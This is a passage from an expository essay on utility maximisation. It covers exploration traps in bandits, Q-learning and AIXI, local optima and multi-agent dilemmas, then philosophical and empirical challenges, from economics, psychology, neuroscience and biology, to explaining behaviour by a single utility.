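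For example, suppose someone eats at either an old café or a new one every day. They know the old café serves a good meal half the time. They know nothing about the new one, so they treat every rate of good meals from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A good meal is worth 1, a bad one 0, and γ is 0.75. Always eating at the old café is then worth 0.5/(1 − 0.75) = 2.

The diner does better by trying the new café once and staying only if the first meal is good. A good meal would raise their estimate of its success rate from 1/2 to 2/3, so staying there would be worth (2/3)/(1 − 0.75), or about 2.67. The whole plan is worth

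0.5 + 0.75 × (0.5 × 2.67 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.25.

If the first meal is bad, the estimate falls to 1/3. Eating at the new café again, and choosing as well as possible after that, is now worth only about 1.87, so the diner goes back to the old café. They never eat at the new one again, so their estimate stays at 1/3.

Suppose the new café really serves a good meal 80% of the time. The diner has a 20% chance of giving up after one visit. They will also give up after a good meal followed by two bad ones, which adds another 3.2%. So they have at least a 23% chance of spending the rest of their life at the worse café, even though they have made no mistake.

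John Gittins found a simple way to make such choices. An option's Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment and trying the option while remaining free to switch to the payment later. The optimal policy is to choose the option with the highest index at each step. For γ = 0.75, *Gittens Index* (2019) lists an index of about 0.62 for an untried option, 0.43 after one failure and 0.75 after one success. The old café is worth a steady 0.5, so the diner tries the new café but goes back to the old one if the first visit fails.

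If both cafés are new, the diner may never even try the better one. Suppose the first café they choose has a success rate of 70%. Its index will approach 0.7 and may never fall below 0.62. If it never does, the diner never visits the other café, even if that café's success rate is 90%.

*On the Optimal Amount of Experimentation in Sequential Decision Problems* (2009) shows that any optimal policy for an agent that discounts the future eventually stops experimenting. If the diner kept returning to both cafés, they would learn both success rates and then have no reason to go back to the worse café. So they must eventually settle on one café, but it may be the worse one. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows the same for a broad class of problems, in which the agent's beliefs always converge, but not always to the truth.

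These results depend on discounting. A more patient diner will give the new café more chances, but if γ is below 1, they will still stop going after a long enough run of bad meals. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by F. P. Kelly that an agent using the undiscounted version of Gittins's rule does learn which option is better.

### A price that teaches nothing

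An agent can also get stuck because its favourite action provides no information. In an example from Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, the probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p, and the shop does not know which. Suppose prices are in pounds and the shop gives the second formula a probability of 2/3. Its expected revenue per customer is then

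p × [1/3 × (1.4 − 0.9p) + 2/3 × (0.8 − 0.3p)] = p(1 − 0.5p),

which is highest at £1. At that price both formulas predict a 50% chance of a sale, so the shop learns nothing from a sale or a refusal. Its belief stays at 2/3 and its price at £1. Yet the best price is about £0.78 under the first formula and £1.33 under the second, so the shop can be certain that it is charging the wrong price.

This shop considers only the next customer. If it looked further ahead, it might sacrifice some revenue to test another price. But Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that, for some pairs of formulas, even a far-sighted shop can get stuck in this way if it discounts the future. Harrison and colleagues found two simple changes to the short-sighted policy that avoid the problem. With either change, the shop's expected loss from not knowing the right formula stays below a fixed limit, however many customers it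 serves.

### Q-learning

Q-learning is a reinforcement learning method that can guarantee full learning. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much discounted reward it can get if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, which determines how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. As *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem, the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 if

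- there are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often
- for each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

Learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet the last condition. They shrink fast enough for random errors to average out, but slowly enough for the agent to correct any early mistake.

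The diner breaks the second condition by abandoning the new café. Engineers often meet this condition by making the agent choose at random some of the time, say at one step in twenty. Random choice is not enough if the agent can enter a set of states that it cannot leave. As *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) points out, a learner that enters such a set will try the actions outside it only finitely often. For example, an agent that walks into room C will never learn about the loop if C has no exit and nobody returns the agent to the start.

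The theorem is also about the agent's estimates, not its behaviour. An agent that continues to act at random on one step in twenty will keep making choices it has learned are bad. If engineers make the random choices rarer over time, while ensuring that each action still occurs infinitely often, the agent's behaviour approaches an optimal policy, which may itself be a loop.

### Universal Bayesian agents

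More intelligence does not remove the problem. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2000, gives some probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities on everything it observes, and maximises expected discounted reward. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI fails to learn to act optimally in some computable environments, contrary to an earlier conjecture recounted in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025).

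Leike and Hutter show how badly AIXI can fail if it starts with the wrong probabilities. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.2 at every step and another gives 1, the highest possible reward. We can give AIXI a strong initial belief that the world will behave normally as long as AIXI pulls the first lever, but that doing anything else will make every later reward 0. Leike and Hutter call this a "dogmatic prior".

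If AIXI gives this world a probability of 91%, it sees only a 9% chance that it can try the other lever without being ruined. Trying that lever is therefore worth at most 0.09 per step on average, less than 0.2. AIXI will never revise this probability, because the two worlds look the same until it disobeys. It learns to predict the results of its own actions very well, but not what would happen if it acted differently.

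The same construction can keep AIXI in any loop that gives more than a small reward. It can also make AIXI predict only a third of the digits in a binary sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right. Both results rely on deliberately perverse starting beliefs, which Leike and Hutter think we should regard as unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of natural starting beliefs, and the argument applies to Bayesian learners in general.

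However, an agent's behaviour approaches the optimum if the environment is a Markov decision process in which the agent can never cut itself off from any state, and the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

Researchers can also make an agent explore more. An agent called BayesExp explores enough for its average shortfall from the optimum to shrink to zero in every computable environment. However, the optimum here is only the best the agent could do from its current situation. If BayesExp falls into a trap it cannot leave, it counts as optimal once it does as well as possible there. It may also have to take actions that it expects to be dangerous or to lose it a lot of reward. Leike and Hutter therefore doubt that this is a good standard of optimality.

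### Local optima

Even an agent that knows all the rewards can get stuck if it considers only small changes. Suppose a machine has two switches. It gives a reward of 2 per step if both are up, 5 if both are down, and nothing otherwise. An agent that starts with both switches up, flips one at a time and keeps only immediate improvements will never get more than 2 per step. Having both switches up is a local optimum, meaning it is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

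Natural selection has the same limitation. The Templeton Foundation lists lineages that move towards "adaptive peaks" among its examples of goal-directed systems. But a lineage on a low peak may be unable to reach a higher one if the intermediate forms survive less well.

The procedure for improving policies in finite decision processes avoids this trap because it also improves the agent's actions in states the agent never visits. Suppose the agent's policy is never to touch the switches. The procedure changes this policy so that the agent would flip the second switch if the first were down. After that change, flipping the first switch yields 0 for one step and 5 at every later step, which is better than a steady 2 if γ is above 0.4.

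### Several agents

If two agents each control one switch and both receive the machine's payments, neither can gain by flipping only its own switch. They can therefore get stuck at 2, even though they want the same thing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents end up in a bad state because they want different things. Suppose two people fish in the same lake. If both hold back, they earn 3 each. If both overfish, they earn 1 each. If only one overfishes, that person earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Whatever one person does, the other earns 1 more by overfishing. Two people who maximise their own earnings therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3. A single agent that controlled both boats and maximised total earnings would hold back.

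Learning can create the same dilemma. Suppose either of two neighbours could try a new café. The visitor would lose 1 unit of utility on average, before counting the information gained, which is worth 0.8 to each neighbour. A visit would leave them 0.6 better off in total, but the visitor would be 0.2 worse off, so neither will go alone. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) reviews models in which several rational agents can learn from each other's experiments. In one class of models, agents receive clear news only if the risky option is good. In the standard solution, a group of any size does no more experimenting in total than one agent would do alone. The agents are better off than they would be alone, because they share the experimenting, but they would all do better if they could agree to experiment for longer. Other solutions, such as taking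 turns, can reduce or remove the loss.

Agents may also stop each other from learning. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006), a customer who plans to come back may refuse a high price they would be happy to pay, to keep the shop from learning how much they value the product. The shop then often does best to charge a price that reveals nothing about that value.

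### Goals as attractors

Many systems reliably end up in particular states without comparing alternatives. Heylighen identifies goals with far-from-equilibrium attractors, which are states or patterns that a system needs a flow of energy to maintain. The states that lead to an attractor form its basin. The system compensates for a disturbance that leaves it in the same basin, but a larger disturbance can send it to a different attractor.

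Suppose a system's state is a digit from 0 to 9, and at each step the system squares the digit and keeps the last digit of the result. If it starts at 2, it goes to 4 and then to 6, where it stays because 6 × 6 = 36. It reaches 6 from 2, 4 and 8, and it reaches 1 from 3, 7 and 9. If it starts at 0 or 5, it stays there. If we change a 6 to an 8, the system returns to 6, but if we change it to a 7, the system goes to 1.

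Any deterministic system with finitely many states eventually enters a cycle, which may consist of a single state. If there are N states, the system repeats one within N steps. Since each state always leads to the same next state, the system then goes through the same sequence of states over and over. This also applies to an agent with a fixed rule and a finite memory, if we count its memory as part of the state. If chance plays a role, the system instead ends up in a set of states that it never leaves.

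An optimal agent going round the loop between A and B has therefore reached a cycle, but so has a faulty controller that leaves the heating off forever. A system can settle into a pattern, and return to it after a disturbance, even when a better pattern is available. If the agent is patient enough and nothing happens by chance, an optimal policy does lead to the best cycle within reach, because a policy that led to a worse one would not be optimal.

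Heylighen argues that resilient attractors tend to form by themselves in complex networks of chemical reactions, and that the first goal-directed systems may have arisen this way. This would explain why goals that are easy to maintain are common, but resilience is not the same as utility. If we replace the digit with a random one every thousand steps, the system will spend about 40% of its time at 1, 40% at 6, and 10% each at 0 and 5, whatever utilities we assign the digits.

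## Does a single utility explain what moves people and animals?

A utility function can represent an agent's choices without describing anything inside the agent. Economists have often also used utility functions to describe what people want, judge what is good for them and explain why they act as they do. Philosophers have objected to all three uses. Psychologists and neuroscientists have looked for a single utility in behaviour and in the brain.

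### One ranking for several jobs

Suppose we say that anyone who chooses x over y prefers x, and define their utility as a number that is higher for whatever they prefer. The economist Amartya Sen points out in *Rational Fools* (1977) that anyone who chooses consistently will then find it hard to avoid maximising their own utility, whether they are selfish or devoted to a cause. If we also call this number the person's interest, everyone is self-interested by definition.

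Sen distinguishes two reasons for helping others. Suppose you learn that the police are torturing a stranger. If the news makes you feel ill, you have sympathy, and stopping the torture would make you better off too. If you feel no worse but think it is wrong and are ready to act, you have a commitment. Commitment can lead people to choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another, so we can't infer their welfare from their choices.

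*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's description of a person with one preference ordering for every purpose as "a bit of a fool". John Harsanyi had suggested giving each person two rankings, one personal and one ethical. Sen replied that two rankings do not settle what to do when they conflict, and proposed a ranking of rankings. For example, someone who prefers steak to lentils may wish they had a vegetarian's preferences. A utility function over dinners records only that they choose steak, but the wish may help us predict that they will sign up for a vegetarian cookery course.

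Commitments can also produce choices that fit no utility function over the available items. In Sen's 1993 example, a polite guest takes nothing when there is one apple left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. The first choice implies that taking nothing has a higher utility than taking an apple, and the second implies the reverse. We can make a utility function fit by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate outcome, but this is fine individuation again, and we only know which outcomes to separate because we know about manners.

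Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, shares most of Sen's criticisms but would keep a single notion of preference and study the many factors that determine it. On this view, the guest has one overall preference in each situation, which depends on both hunger and manners. This is a good reply to the claim that we need several kinds of preference. But it also means that the preference itself needs explaining, and that hunger and manners explain it.

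### Valuing things in different ways

In a 1993 book, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value things in different ways, not only to different degrees. They may love their children, respect their colleagues and be in awe of a mountain. Piper (1996), in *Making Sense of Value*, explains that in Anderson's theory each way of valuing something combines feelings, attention, reasoning and conduct, and has its own standards. Parents who love their children are proud when the children do well, alarmed when they are in danger and ready to rescue them. Parents who felt the pride but only mild regret at the danger would not really love their children.

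Anderson thinks it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because we care about the people, animals and things in them. What it makes sense to value also depends on the past. Someone may cherish an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to them, and it would make sense to stop if the friend became an enemy. Anderson concludes that if goods are not commensurable, it makes no sense to maximise their values.

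A defender of utility theory can rightly reply that a utility function may depend on who gave the bracelet and what happened afterwards, and that the theory applies whether the numbers come from love, respect or greed. But to predict whether a copy will have the same utility as the original, we need to know how the person values the object. Suppose someone would pay up to £500 to keep the bracelet and up to £500 to keep their bicycle. If a thief takes both and an insurer offers identical replacements, the new bicycle will make up for the loss of the old one, but the new bracelet won't.

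Piper makes a different objection, to Anderson's view that people can value something in a particular way only if their society has norms for expressing it. Piper describes a television commercial in which a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and gives her a jewellery box containing a ceramic clown pin. He may love her but be bad at showing it. If valuing required following shared norms, it would also be hard to see how anyone could invent a new way of expressing love. Piper's objection counts against Anderson's account of what ways of valuing are, but not against the claim that there are several.

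### Intentions

Suppose two roads to the airport are equally good. Utility theory ranks them equally and gives no reason to choose one over the other. But a driver who decides on Monday to take the coast road can arrange to pick up a friend on the way. Bratman (1984) argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are planning creatures, who often settle in advance on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive. Their plans then guide what they do later and help them coordinate with others.

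Unlike desires, intentions also have to be compatible with each other, given what the person believes. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing there isn't time for both. But it would be irrational to intend to do both, because a plan is no use for coordination if the planner believes it is impossible to carry out.

Bratman uses this difference in a puzzle about two video games. A player with a joystick in each hand aims at a target in each game. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the player knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. Trying for both is still sensible, and if the player hits the first target, they hit it intentionally. Yet they can't have intended to hit it, because they were trying just as hard to hit the second, so they would have had to intend to hit both, which would be irrational. Bratman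 concludes that we can do something intentionally without having intended to do exactly that.

Expected utility theory easily explains the player's choice. If aiming at one target gives a 20% chance of a reward and aiming at both gives a 15% chance of hitting each, aiming at both is better because it raises the chance of a reward to 30%. But the theory does not distinguish what the player is trying to do from what they can base further plans on.

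Bratman (1987) developed these ideas into a theory in which intentions are parts of incomplete plans that people fill in as they go. Some philosophers reply that an intention is just a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. On this view, the driver wants to reach the airport, believes that turning left at the junction will help, and will turn left there without thinking any further. That account explains the turn, but not why the driver stopped considering the other road.

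A better reply is that reconsidering takes time, so sticking to a decision usually has higher expected utility. An agent with unlimited time to calculate could choose afresh at every point, and would need to keep to a plan mainly when others were relying on it. On this reply, intentions are compatible with maximising utility, but they still belong in an explanation of how people act, because people cannot recalculate everything.

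### Utility as a summary of choices

The standard answer to all three philosophers is that utility is a summary of choices, not a claim about motives. This raises a new objection, that utility explains nothing. Saying that Ann took tea because it had more utility for her is circular if we know that it had more utility only because she took it.

Sen makes this objection too, but accepts that the theory is not empty, because people's choices could turn out to be inconsistent. This is hard to test, because someone who chooses fish over chicken today and chicken over fish tomorrow may be inconsistent, but may also like variety or have changed their mind. Sen thinks a poll of economists would find that some believe the theory is impossible to refute, some believe it has survived every test so far, and some believe it is plainly false.

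Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the objections that explaining choices by revealed preferences is circular and that a summary of choices gives no causes. Both objections assume a view of explanation that Vredenburgh rejects. If we can explain something by bringing many facts under one pattern, a utility function may explain a single choice by showing that it fits the same pattern as hundreds of others. This works only if the function also predicts new choices.

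To summarise someone's choices, we also have to specify what they were choosing between. A guest who takes the last apple without noticing that it is the last has not chosen fruit over manners. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that we need some information about people's minds to describe their options, but argues that preferences themselves can be patterns of behaviour. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) argues that the recent defences of the theory fail.

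Even if one of them succeeds, a summary of choices can't do everything economists use preference for. Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'*, notes that economists base their accounts of behaviour, welfare and rationality on preference. A summary of choices covers only behaviour. It can't show that people are better off when they get what they choose, because they may have chosen it out of commitment. It can show that their choices are consistent, but not that they have good reasons for them.

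Treating motivation as a single utility also makes some behaviour harder to predict. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported an experiment in ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. If we had summarised the parents' earlier choices as a trade-off between time and money, we would have predicted fewer late arrivals. Instead the number roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. This is probably because parents had felt obliged to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. We can include guilt in a utility function, but the prediction improves because we know about the guilt.

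### Preference reversals

Even a summary is possible only if people's choices are consistent enough to summarise. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a case where they are not. They asked people to choose between pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, and later to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. One pair was as follows:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
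|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

Many people chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. If someone chooses the safe bet but asks $4 for it and $6 for the long shot, no utility function fits both answers, because the prices imply that the long shot has the higher utility and the choice implies the opposite.

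Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the result, suspecting that the participants were confused or had no reason to answer carefully. They paid people according to their answers, and the reversals were as common as before.

These people do not necessarily have cyclic preferences. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman compared people's prices with their choices between each bet and a fixed sum of money. Only about 10% of the reversals came from cyclic choices. In about two-thirds, people had set too high a price on the long shot. Someone might ask $6 for it, for example, but choose $5 in cash over the bet. When people have to answer in dollars, they seem to give more weight to the prize, which is also in dollars.

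So one utility function may well fit most of these people's choices, and another the prices they put on bets. The evidence counts against the idea that people consult one stored value whenever someone asks them about a bet. There is also evidence that exploitation can change behaviour. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu found in 1990 that most reversals disappeared after experimenters had used them a few times to take people's money.

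### Budget tests

Economists have a more general test, which works with ordinary shopping. Suppose someone spends £10 on fruit on each of two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples and 2 pears |
| Tuesday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples and 4 pears |

Suppose a shopper spends more than £8 on fruit on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday they could have bought Tuesday's fruit for £8, and on Tuesday they could have bought Monday's fruit for £8. If they always want more fruit, Monday's purchase implies that they prefer Monday's fruit, and Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a list of purchases fits some utility function that increases with every good if and only if the list contains no such contradiction, whether direct or through a chain of other purchases.

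Afriat also suggested scoring the inconsistency by shrinking all the budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. With only £8 each day, this shopper could never have bought the other day's fruit and had change left over, so the score is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

In a 2014 study, Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave this kind of test to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide money between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. The average score was 0.88, so people came fairly close to maximising some utility function. People who scored higher also tended to be wealthier, even after the economists allowed for income and education. Federico Echenique and colleagues used records of household food purchases to estimate how much money a trader could extract from such inconsistencies. They found many inconsistencies,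 but most were not severe.

Children's choices become more consistent as they grow up. In 2001 William Harbaugh and colleagues had children and university students choose bundles of snacks and juice. About a quarter of the seven-year-olds made no inconsistent choices, compared with about 60% of the 11-year-olds. The university students did only slightly better than the 11-year-olds.

Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos ran a version of the test with capuchin monkeys, which they had taught to trade metal tokens for food. Suppose a monkey has 12 tokens and buys six pieces of apple and six cubes of jelly at one token each. The experimenters then halve the price of apple and give the monkey nine tokens, just enough for the same food as before. If it now buys fewer than six pieces of apple, its choices are inconsistent, because it could have bought that combination at the old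 prices, with tokens to spare, and chose not to. The monkeys passed the test by buying more of whichever food had become cheaper.

The monkeys' choices fit a single utility function less well when the experimenters changed how they presented the food. One experimenter showed a monkey one piece of apple and then gave it either one or two. Another showed it two pieces and then gave it either one or two, with the same odds. The monkeys chose the first experimenter about 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that monkeys, like people, dislike losses relative to what they expect. Other researchers later suggested that delays in handing over the food could explain the result. On either explanation, a utility function over amounts of apple doesn't fully explain the monkeys' choices.

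Passing a budget test reveals little about a person's motives. James Andreoni and John Miller gave students tokens to divide between themselves and a stranger at different rates of exchange. They reported in 2002 that over 98% of the students made choices consistent, or very nearly consistent, with some utility function. Some students kept everything, while others shared equally or gave most when the exchange rate favoured the stranger. The test does not show whether their generosity came from sympathy or commitment, the two motives Sen distinguishes.

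### A common currency in the brain?

A person who chooses between a sandwich and £5 has to compare them somehow. Many neuroscientists think the brain does this by converting both into a common currency. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher published an experiment in 2011 in which people went without food and water for several hours, then chose between gambles for money, food or water, sometimes in a brain scanner. Activity in one brain area rose mainly with the value of food, and activity in another rose mainly with the value of money. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, activity rose with both, on a common scale. In a 2012 review, Levy and Glimcher found that many other imaging studies pointed to the same region.

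Recordings from single neurons provide similar evidence. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices and worked out how much of one juice each monkey would accept in place of the other. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, fired in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that none of this shows that the brain computes economic value. A better option also attracts more attention, causes more excitement and makes the animal move faster, so neurons that seem to encode value may encode one of these instead. Consistent choices also don't imply that the chooser's brain contains utilities.

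Animals may learn directly what to do, without first learning what each option is worth. Suppose a monkey stores a single number h, its tendency to choose the left lever over the right, and chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e^−h). At first h is 0, so the probability is 50%. If the monkey pulls the left lever and gets juice, h rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. After many trials the monkey will usually pull the better lever. But it can't use h to work out whether the levers are both excellent or both poor, or to compare the left lever with a banana.

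This shows that an animal can choose well between familiar options without a common currency. It is harder to explain how animals and people choose sensibly between things they have never compared, though they could use rules of thumb. The monkey with one number also learns from reward, so its brain must register how good the juice was.

Experiments that interfere with the brain are more informative than recordings. Nathalie Camille and colleagues found that people with damage to the ventromedial part of the frontal lobe made more inconsistent choices on a budget test than healthy people did. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues reported shifting monkeys' choices by electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex while the monkeys looked at the offers. Both results suggest that these regions help produce consistent choices. Neither rules out Hayden and Niv's view, because damaging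 or stimulating a region that compared options in some other way could have the same effects.

### What dopamine neurons signal

Dopamine has seemed to be the best candidate for a single reward signal in the brain. In the 1990s, researchers found that many dopamine neurons fire when an animal gets more reward than it expected and go quiet when it gets less. This matches the prediction error that some reinforcement learning methods use:

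δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total discounted reward the animal expects from state s. In the simplest version of the theory, all dopamine neurons broadcast the same δ.

Dopamine neurons vary in what they respond to. In 2019 Ben Engelhard and colleagues recorded from these neurons in mice running through a virtual maze, where the mice had to count towers on each side to decide which way to turn. Different neurons responded to the mouse's position, its speed or the towers, though most responded to the reward at the end.

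To explain this, Rachel Lee and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the brain splits its prediction of future reward into parts, each using different features of the situation, and that each neuron reports the error in one part. For example, suppose the mouse moves forward, which raises the position-based part from 2 to 3. At the same time, it sees a tower that makes its decision harder, which lowers the tower-based part from 4 to 2. If there is no reward yet and we ignore discounting, one neuron signals +1 and another signals −2. These errors add up to −1, the same as the single error in the older theory.

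Hamidi and Deacon cite these findings as a challenge to the assumption that reward is a scalar. The findings do challenge the idea that all dopamine neurons send the same signal. But in Lee and colleagues' model, the neurons divide up the prediction of a single reward, so their differences are not evidence that the mouse has several goals.

There is better evidence that animals track different kinds of reward separately. In an experiment Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported in 2013, rats learned that a squirt of unpleasantly salty water followed the appearance of a lever, and they avoided the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt. The next time the rats saw the lever, they approached it, before they had tasted the salty water in that state. If they had stored a single low value for the lever, they would have kept avoiding it until they learned otherwise.

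Beren Millidge and colleagues showed in 2024 how an animal could manage this by learning a separate value for each kind of reward and weighting those values by its current needs. Suppose one lever is worth 4 units of food and another 3 units of water. When the animal needs both equally, it prefers the first lever. If its need for water doubles, the second lever is worth 6 and the animal switches immediately. The model predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to food and others more to drink. Millidge and colleagues found signs of this in older recordings, but only from one monkey. Hamidi and Deacon also cite a 2025 study by Weber and colleagues, which found several independent pathways that carry signals about bodily rewards towards the dopamine system.

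The rats and the animal in this model could still maximise one utility function that depends on the state of the body. Like the taxi whose battery penalty doubled, they need separate records because the weights change.

### Agents with several drives

Vamplew and colleagues argue that if several rewards are better than one, we should expect evolution to have favoured organisms that use several, and that organisms do have several objectives and several learning systems. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues published simulations testing whether this arrangement has advantages. Their agents moved around a grid and had to keep several internal variables, such as hunger and thirst, close to their setpoints. Each variable drifted over time, and the agent could correct it by visiting the right place on the grid.

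One type of agent had a single neural network, which learned from changes in one overall measure of need, like the homeostatic drive function. The other type had a separate network for each variable, which learned only from changes in that variable. This agent added up the networks' scores for each move and chose the move with the highest total. If the hunger network gives going left 5 and going right 1, and the thirst network gives them 2 and 4, the totals are 7 and 5, so the agent goes left.

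The agents with several networks kept their variables closer to the setpoints. Their advantage grew with the number of variables, and they coped better when the environment changed. Dulberg and colleagues traced the difference to two causes.

The main advantage of having several networks was exploration. If an agent with one network stops making random moves too early, it may keep to a poor routine and fail to notice when food or water has moved. An agent with several networks explores as a side effect of its competing needs. Once it has drunk enough, hunger takes over and leads it to another part of the grid. The thirst network learns from the trip, even though thirst alone would not have led the agent there.

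The other cause was that each network had a simpler task. With four variables of ten levels each, a single network has to learn the value of each move for 10,000 combinations of levels, while each of four separate networks has to learn it for only ten levels. The real difference is smaller, because neural networks can generalise from one combination to similar ones, but it still grows with every extra variable.

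These results are about how agents learn, and don't show that the agents' overall goal was anything other than a single quantity. Dulberg and colleagues judged both types of agent by how well they kept all their variables near the setpoints, and the agents with several networks still added the scores together before every move. The simulations suggest that an agent may score better on a single measure if it doesn't learn directly from that measure.

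Adding up scores can also go wrong. In 2003 Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described how this happens when each network's scores are calculated as if that network will control the agent's future moves. Suppose an agent stands between food and water, can have only one of them, and each is worth 1 to the corresponding network. Going left for food scores 1 + 0 = 1, and going right for water also scores 1. Waiting scores 0.9 from each network, because each counts its own reward as coming one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the agent waits forever. A network that learned from the total reward would not make this mistake.

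### Evolved motives and fitness

Heylighen's account of how animals came to have many separate motives uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a "vicarious selector", a mechanism that rejects a bad action before it can harm the animal's chances of surviving or reproducing. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The taste stands in for natural selection, which would otherwise work through the deaths of animals that ate poisonous berries.

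Evolution has added new selectors to old ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and the later ability to recognise a thorn bush lets it avoid the pain. The selectors now include hormones, the immune system, the sense of balance and, in people, beliefs and social norms. They deal with different problems over different lengths of time. Heylighen holds that the organism never combines them into a one-dimensional utility function. He compares the way a human brain resolves conflicts between selectors to a discussion between stakeholders.

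However, Heylighen also writes that natural selection has given organisms values aimed at maximising their fitness, roughly their success in surviving and reproducing. If fitness is a single quantity, this looks like a scalar goal.

Biologists have used fitness as a common currency in this way. Suppose a small bird has to decide on a winter afternoon whether to hide or feed, and feeding carries a 10% risk that a hawk will catch it. A hungry bird has a 60% chance of surviving the night if it hides. If it feeds and escapes the hawk, the chance is 90%, so feeding gives it a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance. A well-fed bird has a 95% chance if it hides. Extra food raises that only to 99%, so with the risk from the hawk, feeding gives it about an 89% chance. The bird should therefore feed if it is hungry and hide if it is well fed.

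The bird can make this trade-off without calculating anything, as long as its hunger grows as its reserves fall and can overcome its fear of hawks. Natural selection can adjust the strength of hunger and fear until the bird gets the trade-off roughly right. Ecologists can measure the result by putting out trays of seed and recording how much is left when the animals stop feeding. Many animals leave more seed in exposed trays than in sheltered ones, as if they had an exchange rate between food and danger.

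Heylighen can be right that animals contain many selectors and no utility function, even if fitness is a single quantity. But an animal that is both hungry and afraid has to choose between eating and fleeing. If it settles such conflicts consistently, a utility function can represent its choices, whether or not its brain computes one.

The claim that animals maximise fitness is much weaker. Selectors evolved in particular conditions and can mislead an animal in new ones. Heylighen's example is a fruit that tastes sweet but is poisonous. Natural selection eliminates organisms that systematically make such mistakes, but this may take many generations, and it leaves organisms that are good enough to survive, not the best possible ones. Hamidi and Deacon quote the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1956 that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not in general optimise. They add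 that chance or weaker selection causes some evolutionary change. People who use contraception follow motives that evolved because they led to reproduction, but they are not trying to maximise their fitness.

Fitness is also more complicated than the average number of offspring. Suppose one type of plant leaves two offspring every year, while another leaves one in dry years and 3.5 in wet years. If dry and wet years are equally common, the second type averages 2.25 offspring a year, more than the first type's 2. But after one dry year and one wet year, each plant of the first type has 2 × 2 = 4 descendants, while each plant of the second has 1 × 3.5 = 3.5. When all the plants of a type face the same weather, natural selection favours the type with the higher long-run growth rate, which is a property of the lineage and not of any one plant.

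Sometimes there isn't even a fixed ranking of which type is fittest. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males hold large territories and take mates from blue-throated males. Yellow-throated males sneak into the orange males' territories to mate with females. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow males out. When one type becomes common, the type that beats it starts to spread, so the population cycles among the three. Each type has a definite fitness at any moment, but that fitness depends on how common the other types are, so natural selection never settles on a single best type.

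## Does maximising utility take intelligence?

A small bird can weigh food against danger about as well as a maximiser would, without calculating anything. Things much simpler than birds can fit a utility function. A ball rolling down a hill with plenty of friction loses potential energy all the way, so its path fits a utility function equal to minus its height. Like the marble in a bowl, it has no goal by Heylighen's standards. It also maximises very little, because it stops at the first local optimum, such as a dip halfway down.

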